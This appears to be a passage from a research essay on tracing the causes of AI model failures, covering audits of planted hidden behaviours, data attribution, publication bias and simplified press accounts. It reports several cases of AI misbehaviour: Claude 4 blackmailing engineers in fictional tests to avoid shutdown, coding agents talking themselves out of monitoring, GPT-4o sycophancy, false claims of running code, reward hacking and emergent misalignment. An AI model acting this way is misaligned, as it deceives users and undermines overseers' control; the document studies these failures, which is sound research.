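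The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat access and 58.0 percent with the best tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. How the researchers planted the flaw mattered just as much. Averaged across tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3 percent of runs when the model had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2 percent when the model had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 engineered behaviours. So an engineered flaw is not always easy to find, at least for this agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models.

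Model diffing did much better on a different set of planted flaws. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts or giving risky financial advice. They fed random web text to each model and its original version, and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. The difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. In a model with false beliefs about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". An AI agent that had this information and was allowed five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for an agent that had fifty prompts but not the information.

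Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every fine-tuning example shared a theme, so the network came to represent that theme all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent's average score was above the lowest passing grade. In some models the mixing also weakened the planted belief, so part of the difficulty was that the flaw was weaker. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The experiment still suggests that narrow training makes a flaw easier to find, whether or not anyone planted it.

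There is little evidence on whether natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried one method on both. They trained a small fraction of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to learn it faster. This distinguished five models in which they had planted behaviours from matched controls, which ten attempts to elicit the behaviour had failed to do. It also worked on seven models from the *AuditBench* collection.

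The natural flaw was that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes produces false claims that it has run code. Training 5 percent of the adjustable weights produced 64 percent of the effect of training them all. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive earlier search had failed to find in the model. The method therefore works on at least some natural flaws. But the auditor has to suspect the behaviour first, and other researchers had already discovered this one. A fair comparison would use two models with the same behaviour, one where researchers had planted it and one where it had arisen by itself, and auditors who knew nothing about either model.

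All these experiments test whether an auditor can find a flaw, which is easier than finding its cause. A model organism has usually had only one unusual round of training, so identifying its flaw nearly identifies the cause. An auditor who notices flattery in a commercial model still has to search every stage of its development for the cause. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that flaws that emerge more diffusely may be harder to audit than the ones they planted.

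### Tracing flaws to training examples

Xiao and Aranguri started with a flaw in OLMo 2 that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 is an open model, and its developer, AllenAI, publishes the training data. The model refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the same request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. This behavior appeared during preference training. An automated grader had picked the better answer in each pair, and in some pairs it had picked one that complied with a harmful request over one that refused.

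The researchers found those pairs by measuring how the network's internal activity differed between the two answers and ranking the pairs by how closely that difference resembled the flaw. They removed the top 30,000, about 8 percent of the data, and repeated the training. Harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 7.63 percent to 2.86 percent, while removing 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate only to 6.67 percent. Swapping the labels on the top 30,000 instead, so that the model learned to prefer the refusals, reduced the rate to 1.66 percent.

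Under the grading rules above, this confirms that the mislabelled pairs were a cause. The study's margins of error cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. The three random removals gave rates from 6.67 to 8.18 percent, so a difference of about a point means little, but a fall of nearly five points is hard to attribute to chance.

Nobody engineered this cause, and it was far from discrete. Removing the top 3,000 pairs reduced the rate only to 5.13 percent, so no single pair can have had much effect. The researchers could treat thousands of small influences as one factor because the pairs shared a recognisable fault.

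The same kind of attribution failed on a similar problem in a newer version of the model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 also becomes more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users whatever they say, during preference training. Filtering out as many as 60,000 examples barely reduced this, although the filter worked on other behaviours. Replacing the training method with any of six related ones left the model at least as sycophantic. These experiments narrow the cause to one stage of training, but not to a set of examples that could be removed to fix the problem.

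Attribution is even less reliable in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a known cause by giving a small model a bonus reward for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Standard attribution methods picked out the rewarded answers four to five times as often as chance. But a ranking that ignored the behaviour, and considered only how strongly each training step pushed on the weights, matched or beat the best of these methods in two runs out of three. The methods had found the steps at which the model was learning rather than the specific answers that taught it the word.

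Retraining gave a much clearer result. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal removed the rewarded answers and retrained the model. The model's use of the word on test prompts fell by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing an equal number of random answers had no effect.

Even in Nautiyal's setup, where the cause was planted, the bonus could reinforce the word only after a warm-up on ten worked examples. In one run, the model still gave the word on about 65 percent of test prompts after the rewarded answers were gone. If rewards in commercial training also mostly amplify a model's existing habits, which is compatible with the goblin case, a postmortem that names only the reward will often be incomplete.

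Nautiyal concentrated the cause on purpose, reasoning that researchers can only test an attribution method where there is a cause to find. That is reasonable for one experiment, but if everyone does it, the field will refine its tools on the causes that were easiest to find. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports encouraging results of this sort on fine-tuning datasets that included deliberately bad examples. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced misalignment in every setting, and training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model worse than training on the full mixture.

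The scores are less reliable outside such datasets. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only loosely to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data. Attribution also scores each example separately, so it would not reveal that two kinds of example did harm only in combination, a limitation that *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) acknowledges. An investigator who relies on attribution could therefore miss an interaction even with access to all the training data.

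### Causes found in pretraining text

Tice and colleagues tested a very diffuse cause: all online writing about artificial intelligence. Much of this writing describes AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, and a model that has learned from it may behave the same way when it plays an AI. The researchers used lists of blocked terms to filter out text about AI, as well as hostile descriptions of other intelligent non-human beings. The filter caught about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. The researchers then gave the models thousands of invented two-option dilemmas.

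On the main set of questions, the model trained on all the data chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time, and the model trained on filtered data chose it 31 percent of the time. On a second set, the rates were 40 and 22 percent. The test was imperfect because the researchers replaced the filtered text with repeats of other documents, and their error bars reflect different wordings of the questions, not repeated training runs. But they removed the suspected text and the behaviour changed as predicted, so the grade is "confirmed" for models of this size.

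The text about AI was not the whole cause, because the filtered model still chose the misaligned option in nearly a third of cases. The results for a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs also complicate the diagnosis. It did slightly worse than the ordinary model on the main questions before post-training, but better after both had gone through the same post-training.

Tice and colleagues could run their removal test because they had named a category of text in advance and could write a filter for it. A diffuse cause that doesn't fit such a category would be much harder to test.

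Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, worked backwards from emergent misalignment to text associated with it. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrowly bad answers, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In four open models, they found internal patterns connected with this behaviour, including one that responds to requests for an evil persona. Strengthening that pattern in a well-behaved model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, so the pattern could cause the behaviour. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated such patterns most, and found many stories about villains and domination.

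The stories looked like a convincing explanation before Vetter and colleagues tested them. Fine-tuning models on the documents did not reliably produce misalignment, although fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that an AI had written from the same content did produce it. This does not rule the stories out, because the researchers had to search a substitute for the models' secret pretraining data, and a short round of fine-tuning differs from months of pretraining.

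Anthropic has offered a diagnosis of this kind for a commercial model, Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The company's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, or the conduct might have spread from other parts of training. The third explanation was that safety training had been almost entirely ordinary chat and had not prepared Claude to act by itself with software tools, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. They concluded that the third explanation was largely responsible.

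In support, they showed that training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, and that a larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These results don't establish that bad text caused the misbehaviour, because good stories might discourage blackmail whatever its source. The diagnosis is therefore only suspected, and the evidence for it is weaker than Tice and colleagues' evidence for their small models.

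Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour to both what the model absorbed in pretraining and the gap in its safety training. Under the coding rules above, internet text counts as an ordinary factor, so the gap is coded as the cause. A post by Anthropic on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, emphasised pretraining instead. It said the company believed that the original source of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil, and that its post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

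## Which explained failures get published

Most diagnoses in the record are there because a company that found the cause of a failure chose to release it. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that aviation has long had mandatory incident reports with findings about causes, while AI had no such requirement when they wrote.

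Whether a developer publishes a failure it has explained may depend on the kind of cause. Suppose a developer has diagnosed 40 failures with single causes and 10 with interacting causes. Publishing half of each would keep the ratio at four to one. If it instead published half of the single-cause failures but only a fifth of the others, readers would see 20 and 2, a ratio of ten to one. Outsiders would need the developer's private list of diagnoses to tell these situations apart. Without it, the evidence comes from companies' apparent motives and the older record of software outages.

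### What a company gains by explaining

Suppose the travel company has diagnosed all three failures of its booking assistant. It can explain the yen prices in two sentences and add that it has restored the old settings file. Explaining the departed flights takes a paragraph, because two updates interacted, but the company can again report a fix. The explanation for the hotel descriptions is harder to publish. The company would have to admit that its assistant still treats poorer districts unfairly and that the cause lies in thousands of reviews. Hotel owners could use the admission in court.

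Anthropic published its postmortem on three faults in Claude's servers on 17 September 2025, one day after it finished repairing the routing fault on its own platform. By then it could describe a remedy for each. It also stated that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. An accidental cause lets a company deny that it did the damage on purpose, which gives it a reason to publish even an embarrassing diagnosis.

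Companies have less reason to publish findings that could be used against them. Harvard's Belfer Center warned that a new US cybersecurity review board would find it nearly impossible to investigate most incidents unless companies were required to cooperate. It also noted that people in the field avoid saying when a security product has failed. But this reluctance applies to unwelcome findings whether they involve one cause or several.

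A short causal chain is also easier to present. In InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, Courtney Nash, a researcher who built a public database of software failures, said that "complex systems fail in complex ways" does not look good in a presentation to a company's board. People want to name what went wrong and promise that it will never happen again. Nash was explaining why companies blame human error, and she drew on experience rather than measurements, but the same pressure could lead a company to publish a simple diagnosis and shelve a complicated one.

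These motives lead companies to publish failures whose causes they can repair, call accidental and explain briefly. None of the motives depends directly on how many causes a failure has. OpenAI never isolated the change that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it could restore the old model, and it still published its fuller account. Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail partly to stories in the pretraining text, and published that diagnosis with a description of new training that reduced the behaviour.

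Companies are probably most likely to keep a diagnosed failure private when they cannot fix it. Failures caused by interactions between recent updates are often easy to fix, since withdrawing one update is enough, but failures with diffuse causes rarely are. If publication distorts the record, it should therefore hide diffuse causes more than interactions.

### How the goblin diagnosis came out

OpenAI gave its account of the goblins after outsiders found an instruction about them. The company had published the code for Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, on GitHub. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, a document there contained what looked like the entire system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, including an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request.

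Willison (2026) quoted the line on his blog on Tuesday 28 April. *Wired* reported on it the same day, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. OpenAI dated its explanation 29 April.

Press attention probably affected when OpenAI published its explanation, but the company may have planned to publish it anyway. The dates only partly support PC Gamer's headline, which presented speculation as having forced the company to explain. OpenAI had already finished its audit and changed its training, which must have taken more than a day, so it had known the suspected cause for at least a short time before publishing it.

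OpenAI suppressed GPT-5.5's goblin habit with an instruction in a file the public could read. Nobody could tell from that instruction whether the habit came from one reward or from a hundred small influences. Failures are therefore more likely to be discovered this way if a developer has patched them in a public file or if they make a good headline, regardless of how many causes they have. If OpenAI had retrained GPT-5.5 instead, reporters would have had no instruction to quote.

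### Publicly reported cloud outages

The closest measured comparison comes from cloud services, such as email, file storage and rented computing power. For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) searched for news of outages at 32 popular services from 2009 to 2015. They found 1,247 news stories and postmortems describing 597 unplanned outages. At least four of the researchers labelled the causes of each outage, using 13 categories such as upgrades, software bugs and power failures.

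Gunawi and colleagues could find no public cause for 355 of the outages, or 59 percent. The other 242 received 340 labels, because an outage could have more than one. They calculated each cause's percentage as a share of those 340 labels, but sometimes describe it as a share of outages. The table shows how much the choice of total changes the percentages for the five most common causes.

| Cause | Outages with this label | Share of the 340 labels | Share of the 242 outages with a public cause | Share of all 597 outages |
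|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 54 | 16% | 22% | 9% |
| Network | 52 | 15% | 21% | 9% |
| Software bug | 51 | 15% | 21% | 9% |
| Configuration | 34 | 10% | 14% | 6% |
| Traffic load | 31 | 9% | 13% | 5% |

An unknown cause here is one missing from the public accounts, though the company may have found it. In 345 of the 355 cases, the accounts also did not mention how the outage ended. In many of those cases, the companies' engineers presumably knew how they had restored service, and often why the fix had worked. Other outages may have ended with a restart that worked for reasons nobody understood. The study cannot distinguish causes that companies found but did not publish from causes they never found, so it can't show whether the kind of cause affected publication.

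The study by Gunawi and colleagues counted only outages that had reached the news, and it shows that publicity alone often fails to reveal a cause. A small change in a chatbot's answers is easier for customers to overlook than an email outage, and the chatbot's developer is under less pressure to explain it.

Several of the fullest accounts describe complicated failures. In a 2014 outage of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, an operator's mistaken configuration changes during an upgrade exposed bugs in the storage servers. The study gave this outage four labels. In an Amazon outage, a configuration error combined with a flood of traffic as the system tried to make new copies of stored data. Accounts like these should be rare if companies usually suppressed complicated diagnoses. But both outages were so serious that the companies had to explain them at length, and the study has no comparable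 information about smaller ones.

The average of 1.4 labels per outage does not measure how often causes interacted. A single event, such as a faulty update to network equipment, could be labeled both an upgrade and a network failure. Thirteen outages had that pair of labels. Under the coding rules above, the flood of traffic at Amazon might count as a step by which the configuration error caused the outage, like the transfer in the goblin case.

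Short accounts of outages can hide causes. When a company blamed "a configuration problem", Gunawi and colleagues applied only the configuration label, because they could not know whether a bug or an operator had caused the problem. The rule was sensible, but it makes an outage with three causes and a one-line explanation look the same as an outage with one cause. The number of causes recorded for an outage therefore depends partly on how much the company wrote.

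The record also depends on which companies publish accounts of their failures. One social media service averaged 23 reported outages a year, far more than any other service in the study, mostly because its own press releases disclosed them. Gunawi and colleagues took this as a sign of openness and warned readers not to rank services by the study's figures. The record of neural network failures has the same weakness. Five of the seven failures classified earlier came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the habits of two companies could easily be mistaken for facts about neural networks.

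### A quarter of software reports name a root cause

In 2021 the software company Verica launched the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a larger public collection of reports on software failures. ITOps Times reported that it contained 1,803 reports from 598 organisations at the time. Verica said that only a quarter of the reports identified a root cause, the single underlying cause that many engineers look for after a failure. This seems at first to count against the idea that companies prefer tidy explanations.

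If companies published mainly the failures they could trace to one cause, that share should have been much higher. But the figure depends on what counts as a report. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) lists social media posts, status pages, news articles and conference talks alongside full postmortems. The database records a method of analysis only if the report mentions one. So the remaining three quarters could include both a two-line notice that the website is down and a careful account of five contributing factors.

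The notice belongs with the failures that have no public cause, while the careful account is a complicated diagnosis that a company did publish. Verica's announcement implied that most organisations had not taken the time to look for a root cause. Nash thinks they should stop looking for one because the search ends too early, and recommends describing contributing factors instead. An engineer who followed her advice would move a report out of the quarter of reports that identify a root cause, without learning anything different about the failure.

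The following year's figures have a similar problem. By December 2022 the database covered nearly 10,000 incidents, and Verica announced that root cause analysis seemed to be declining in organisations of all sizes. Its evidence was that reports based on such analysis had not increased in proportion to the database. However, Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, mentions about 7,000 incidents from status pages, which tend to be much less detailed than postmortems. Adding thousands of brief notices would lower the share of root-cause reports even if engineers had not changed how they investigate.

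Researchers who study only the more detailed reports face the reverse problem. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, a student project at Delft University of Technology, used a language model to extract details such as the root cause and the triggering change from 348 reports in the database. It describes software changes as a leading cause of failures in operation. That fits the idea that recent, engineered causes dominate published accounts, but it does not show why. Changes might cause most failures, or they might be the causes that companies find and disclose most often.

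### Guessing the causes of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI systems. Outsiders seldom know the exact technical causes of these incidents, so Pittaras and McGregor had annotators label each cause as "known" if it was nearly certain or "potential" if it was only likely. An early set of 41 incidents, 12.4 percent of the database at the time, had an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident.

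Many of the labels may be guesses, so this may be weaker evidence that AI failures have several causes than it looks. If an incident had one cause but the annotators could not tell which of four candidates it was, they might have listed all four as potential causes. The categories are also broad ("distributional bias" covers many different faults), and two of them could describe the same fault.

Of all the labels, 48.68 percent were known and 51.32 percent were potential. These figures cover labels for each system's purpose and technology as well as for the causes of failure. Each incident had an average of 1.20 purpose labels and 2.43 technology labels. Pittaras and McGregor say that the purpose is nearly always known. If every purpose label was known, only about 39 percent of the technology and cause labels were known. The share for causes alone was probably lower, since outsiders can often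 find out what technology a system used.

The method could also repeat old mistakes. Where a report lacked technical detail, annotators were to look up earlier incidents with a similar purpose and technology and consider the causes already assigned to them. An annotator studying a mistranslation would start with the causes assigned to past mistranslations. This is a reasonable way to reach a plausible answer, but if reward signals, for example, were blamed too often in past accounts, annotators would tend to blame them too often in new incidents, and the growing number of such labels would look like independent evidence.

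Pittaras and McGregor described this as early work, and they were more careful than most press accounts because they separated known labels from potential ones. To test the claim about single causes, they would need to publish separate figures for known and potential causes, and record whether multiple causes acted together or were alternatives.

### Simple faults that never become stories

Companies may also not publish single-cause failures because the failures are too dull. An engineer who corrects a wrong setting in ten minutes has little reason to write a postmortem, and a company has little reason to release one if few customers noticed. The travel company's problem with yen prices would probably become public only if enough people had complained.

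Anthropic described its workaround for dropped tokens in a postmortem nine months after engineers had added it, and only as background to a more complicated compiler fault. If the workaround had caused no further trouble, the company would have had little reason to mention it. Anthropic also said it does not typically share such technical detail, which suggests that many ordinary repairs remain private.

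Public reports of near misses, faults that somebody fixes before customers notice, are even rarer. They made up less than 1 percent of the reports in Verica's first survey. InfoQ mentions several possible reasons: near misses are harder to detect, they don't trigger a company's formal procedures, and publishing them can hurt its reputation.

Published incidents can be complicated. Nash describes one at GitLab, a company that makes tools for programmers. In 2019 an engineer noticed that a database server in a test environment could not reconnect to another server. The team found that a test certificate, which the servers used to verify one another, had ended up in the live system and expired. The key needed to renew it was missing. Existing connections still worked, but after any interruption the servers would have rejected new ones, and every solution involved restarting all the services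 at once. GitLab published its account even though the outage never happened.

Publication could favor either simple or complicated diagnoses. Companies would leave out some complicated ones because they are embarrassing or take effort to write up, and many simple ones because they are uninteresting. Simple faults are probably much more common among minor failures, which companies publish least. Serious failures attract questions whatever their cause, so dullness should have little effect on whether they are published. A count of postmortems that combines minor and serious failures could hide both kinds of omission.

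### Failures that remain unexplained

Some failures are published without a diagnosis because the behaviour itself is interesting. One example is OpenAI's disclosure about coding agents that had talked themselves out of being monitored.

An older case began in late 2023, when users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, for instance by outlining a program instead of writing it. In December OpenAI replied on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change was not intentional, and that it was looking into a fix. The following month it announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce the problem, but did not identify a cause. A new version can remove a behaviour without anyone learning what caused it, and once the complaints fade, a company has less reason to investigate.

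OpenAI published another unexplained result in April 2025, in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. On a test of questions about people, o3 gave false answers 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the older o1. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct and more false claims, and said it needed more research to understand why.

The o3 result became public because OpenAI routinely ran the test and reported the score. The company did not know the cause when it published the result, so it could not have favoured a simple one. Routine test results are therefore a better starting point for a cohort of failures than postmortems, although developers still choose which tests to report, and a test measures only the failures that somebody thought to look for.

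## Why single-cause accounts are repeated and believed

Few people read postmortems. Most probably learn about a failure from a news report or a one-sentence summary in a research paper. Many reports and papers summarize the goblins in ChatGPT and the flattery in GPT-4o, and anyone can compare these summaries with OpenAI's own accounts.

### How reporters retold the goblin story

OpenAI's explanation was already inconsistent about the number of causes. OpenAI first mentioned many small incentives, then twice referred to "the root cause".

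Reporters mostly followed the later wording. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* called the training of the Nerdy personality "the culprit". Engadget wrote that "a single reward mechanism was responsible" for that personality's tendency to mention creatures. Mother Jones (2026) traced the habit to the personality feature, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that OpenAI had uncovered "the root of the problem". Neither Mother Jones nor Gizmodo mentioned the many small incentives. Supercar Blondie's *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT will keep bringing up goblins* included the remark about them in full.

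The press explained better how the habit spread. The Decoder described a feedback loop in training, and Gizmodo quoted OpenAI on the reuse of the model's answers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT*, the real problem "wasn’t just the Nerdy mode itself" but how the behaviour spread to the rest of the system. So people who read past the headlines could learn about the reuse of answers, the factor most likely to make this a case of interacting causes.

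Dropping the remark about small incentives did little harm, because OpenAI named only one of them. The remark is also equally true of anything else a model does, so it can't explain why this model mentioned goblins so often.

Experts can also simplify a case by fitting it into a category they already know. In an interview with Northeastern Global News (2026), Riedl explained the goblins as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score. He suggested that the model had learned a much narrower version of "nerdy" than OpenAI intended. In its post, OpenAI does not use the term "reward hacking" and says it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors. The explanations are compatible, but Riedl emphasised the model's shortcut and OpenAI its own scoring.

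### Which account of the flattery survived

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April 2025, gave user feedback as the cause of the model's flattery, but OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May described user feedback as one of several contributors.

Reporters who wrote between those dates had only the earlier explanation, and they generally passed it on accurately. VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI had put too much emphasis on short-term indicators, and BusinessGhana ran a similar story. Live Science wrote that oversights in the feedback system "were to blame" (*'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*). The Decoder updated *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) on 28, 29 and 30 April but not after the fuller account appeared, so the article gives only the earlier explanation.

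Some writers did report the fuller account. Willison quoted the passage about the combined changes, and techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* mentioned user feedback, memory and fresher data.

Other writers had the fuller account and still reduced it to one factor. In *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, Tangermann quotes OpenAI's description of the new thumbs signal and then its statement that "these changes" had weakened the primary reward signal. He leaves out memory and fresher data, so "these changes" seems to refer to the thumbs signal alone. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes details that OpenAI had given only in May, such as the testers' feeling that the model was slightly off, but it attributes the flattery to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically the thumbs ratings.

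OpenAI made it easy to mistake one cause for the whole explanation. It used the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as its example of a change and explained how that signal worked. It gave memory one sentence, half of which was a disclaimer, and did not explain the fresher data. A reporter with room for one cause would naturally choose the one OpenAI had described.

The simplified version then entered academic papers. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) attributes the problem to the thumbs signal and describes "this change" as weakening the primary signal, where OpenAI had used the plural. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of clinical-style case reports on AI models, identifies "the causal mechanism" as a miscalibrated feedback loop and omits OpenAI's "may have". It lists OpenAI's public communications of April 2025 as its source, which would exclude the fuller account. *From Preference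 Data to Personalization* (2026) cites the April post as the "official post-mortem".

In November 2025, The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, described the failure with a metaphor: a company "turns a dial" and destabilises some of its users. A dial is a fair image for a company adjusting its product, but it allows for only one cause.

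These examples show that writers can repeat the simpler story even when a correction has been public for months or is open on their screen. The examples are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often writers drop causes.

### Why people prefer fewer causes

Limited space explains some of this, but readers may also find explanations with one cause more convincing. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested this in four experiments in which participants diagnosed imaginary patients with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could each explain one. Participants preferred the single disease when nothing else distinguished the explanations. When given information about how common the diseases were, they did not accept the two-disease explanation until it was about four times as likely as the other.

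Preferring fewer causes is often sensible. If two unrelated diseases each affect one person in 100, only one person in 10,000 will have both. A single disease that affects one person in 1,000 is ten times as likely to be the explanation.

This argument is much weaker for GPT-4o. OpenAI had put the changes to feedback, memory and data in the same update, so there was no doubt that all three had happened. An explanation that involves all three therefore doesn't require an unlikely coincidence. It does require that the changes were harmful together, but that isn't improbable just because there were three of them.

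Lombrozo also found that people who settled on a simple but unlikely diagnosis tended to overestimate how common that disease was. If readers of postmortems do the same, those who accept that a reward caused the flattery will overestimate how often rewards cause failures, and will find the next such explanation more plausible.

Later research suggests that the preference for simple explanations is weaker for failures caused by interactions, the kind that matters most here. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults judged simple and complex explanations. They preferred simple ones most strongly when one or two causes had to explain two separate effects, as in Lombrozo's diagnoses. The preference was only modest when they chose between one cause and two causes that jointly produced one effect, which is usually how an interaction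 works. Under another causal structure, they preferred the complex explanation. This suggests that people are more tempted to assume a single cause when a system shows several symptoms at once, as Claude did in August and September 2025.

The simplicity of an explanation seems to depend less on its number of steps than on its number of starting points. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* and related research count an explanation as simple if it has few unexplained causes. This may be why reporters could describe the whole goblin feedback loop and still blame a single cause. The explanation has several steps, but they all seem to begin with the Nerdy reward.

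People do not always favour simple explanations, however. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) argue in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* that people use two opposing rules of thumb. They treat a simple explanation as more likely before they see the evidence, but expect a complex one to fit the evidence better. A postmortem with six contributing factors could therefore seem more thorough than it is.

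### How a known outcome changes the evidence

Hindsight bias is the tendency to consider an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, had people read about a historical or clinical event with four possible outcomes. Some groups read only the description. Others also read a sentence that presented one outcome as the true one, although it was false for three of every four of these groups. Participants then estimated how likely each outcome had been and rated the relevance of each fact in the description.

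People who were told an outcome judged it more likely, even when it was false. They also changed their minds about which facts were relevant. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism" because the reported outcome came to seem relatively inevitable.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o contains a possible example. OpenAI later wrote that its testers' remarks about the model feeling slightly off "were hinting at something important". They may have been, but OpenAI did not report how often testers had said the same about updates that caused no trouble. Without that number, readers can't tell how strong a warning the remarks were.

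Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts, two of which failed. Seda and colleagues (2025) reported one of the failures in *Hindsight Bias* and concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. Chen and colleagues (2021) closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* and did find the bias.

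The evidence for hindsight bias goes well beyond one experiment. In *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, Blank, Musch and Pohl counted more than 150 articles and book chapters and two meta-analyses in the three decades after Fischhoff's study. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 61 percent with hindsight and 50 percent when they judged it as if they did not know the result. People who gave the hindsight judgement first could still lower their estimates when asked to set the outcome aside, so readers may be able to correct for the bias if someone reminds them to.

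Hindsight bias also has more than one form, and the forms don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their predictions as closer to what happened than they had been. Yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it occurred, the reverse of the usual effect.

Hindsight bias helps explain why readers trust the diagnosis a company gives them, but not why that diagnosis has one cause. Fischhoff studied the effect of knowing an outcome and did not vary the number of causes. If learning the official explanation makes the earlier clues seem obvious, it should do so for an explanation with three causes as well.

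### Investigators find what they look for

The people who write the original accounts can also stop investigating too early. In 1995 John Carroll, who studied how nuclear plants and other hazardous industries review incidents, called the temptation to do this "root cause seduction". Finding a root cause relieves the discomfort of uncertainty and lets everyone get on with the repair. Bisection makes the temptation worse because it identifies one change even when the failure needed two.

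What investigators find also depends on how they think accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that all used complex linear models, in which an accident happens when several chains of events and weakened safeguards coincide. The paper argues that the causes investigators find reflect their model's assumptions, and that these causes then become specific problems to fix.

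A complex linear model allows for many causes, so investigators who followed these manuals would not be looking for just one. They would be more likely to miss accidents in which ordinary parts of a system affect one another without any part failing. The study examined manuals and did not observe investigators at work. A direct test would be to give several teams the same accident but different accident models, then compare their reports.

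The principle does fit OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins. The company already suspected its personality training when it audited its reward signals. The audit could reveal a reward that favoured goblins, but not a cause in the pretraining text. OpenAI had some evidence against such a cause, because it expected a broad internet trend to spread more evenly across ChatGPT than the goblins had. But a habit can have one source in the pretraining text and another in a reward that amplifies it.

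*Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2011) describes a related mistake in investigations of industrial accidents. Investigators usually find that somebody had departed from the rules, and some investigation practices treat any such departure as a cause. But people depart from written procedures constantly, usually without harm. A software team can make the same mistake with a change log. Something nearly always changed shortly before a failure, so a recent change is weak evidence of the cause until somebody tests it.

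Repeated findings can seem to confirm the assumption that produced them. *Behind Human Error* reports, in a chapter on hindsight bias, that investigators typically attribute more than 70 percent of critical incidents in large complex systems to human error. This consistency built confidence that human error was the problem, but it could also mean that investigators kept stopping once they found a human error. If AI developers usually look for a recent change or a faulty reward, a long list of failures attributed to those causes could likewise reflect where developers stopped looking.

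Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in his 1998 treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* that attributing an accident to an isolated root cause is fundamentally wrong. Hospitals, power plants and similar systems have many layers of defence, so a single fault seldom causes a disaster. They also always contain many small faults. In Cook's account, an accident happens when several of these combine, each necessary but none sufficient on its own.

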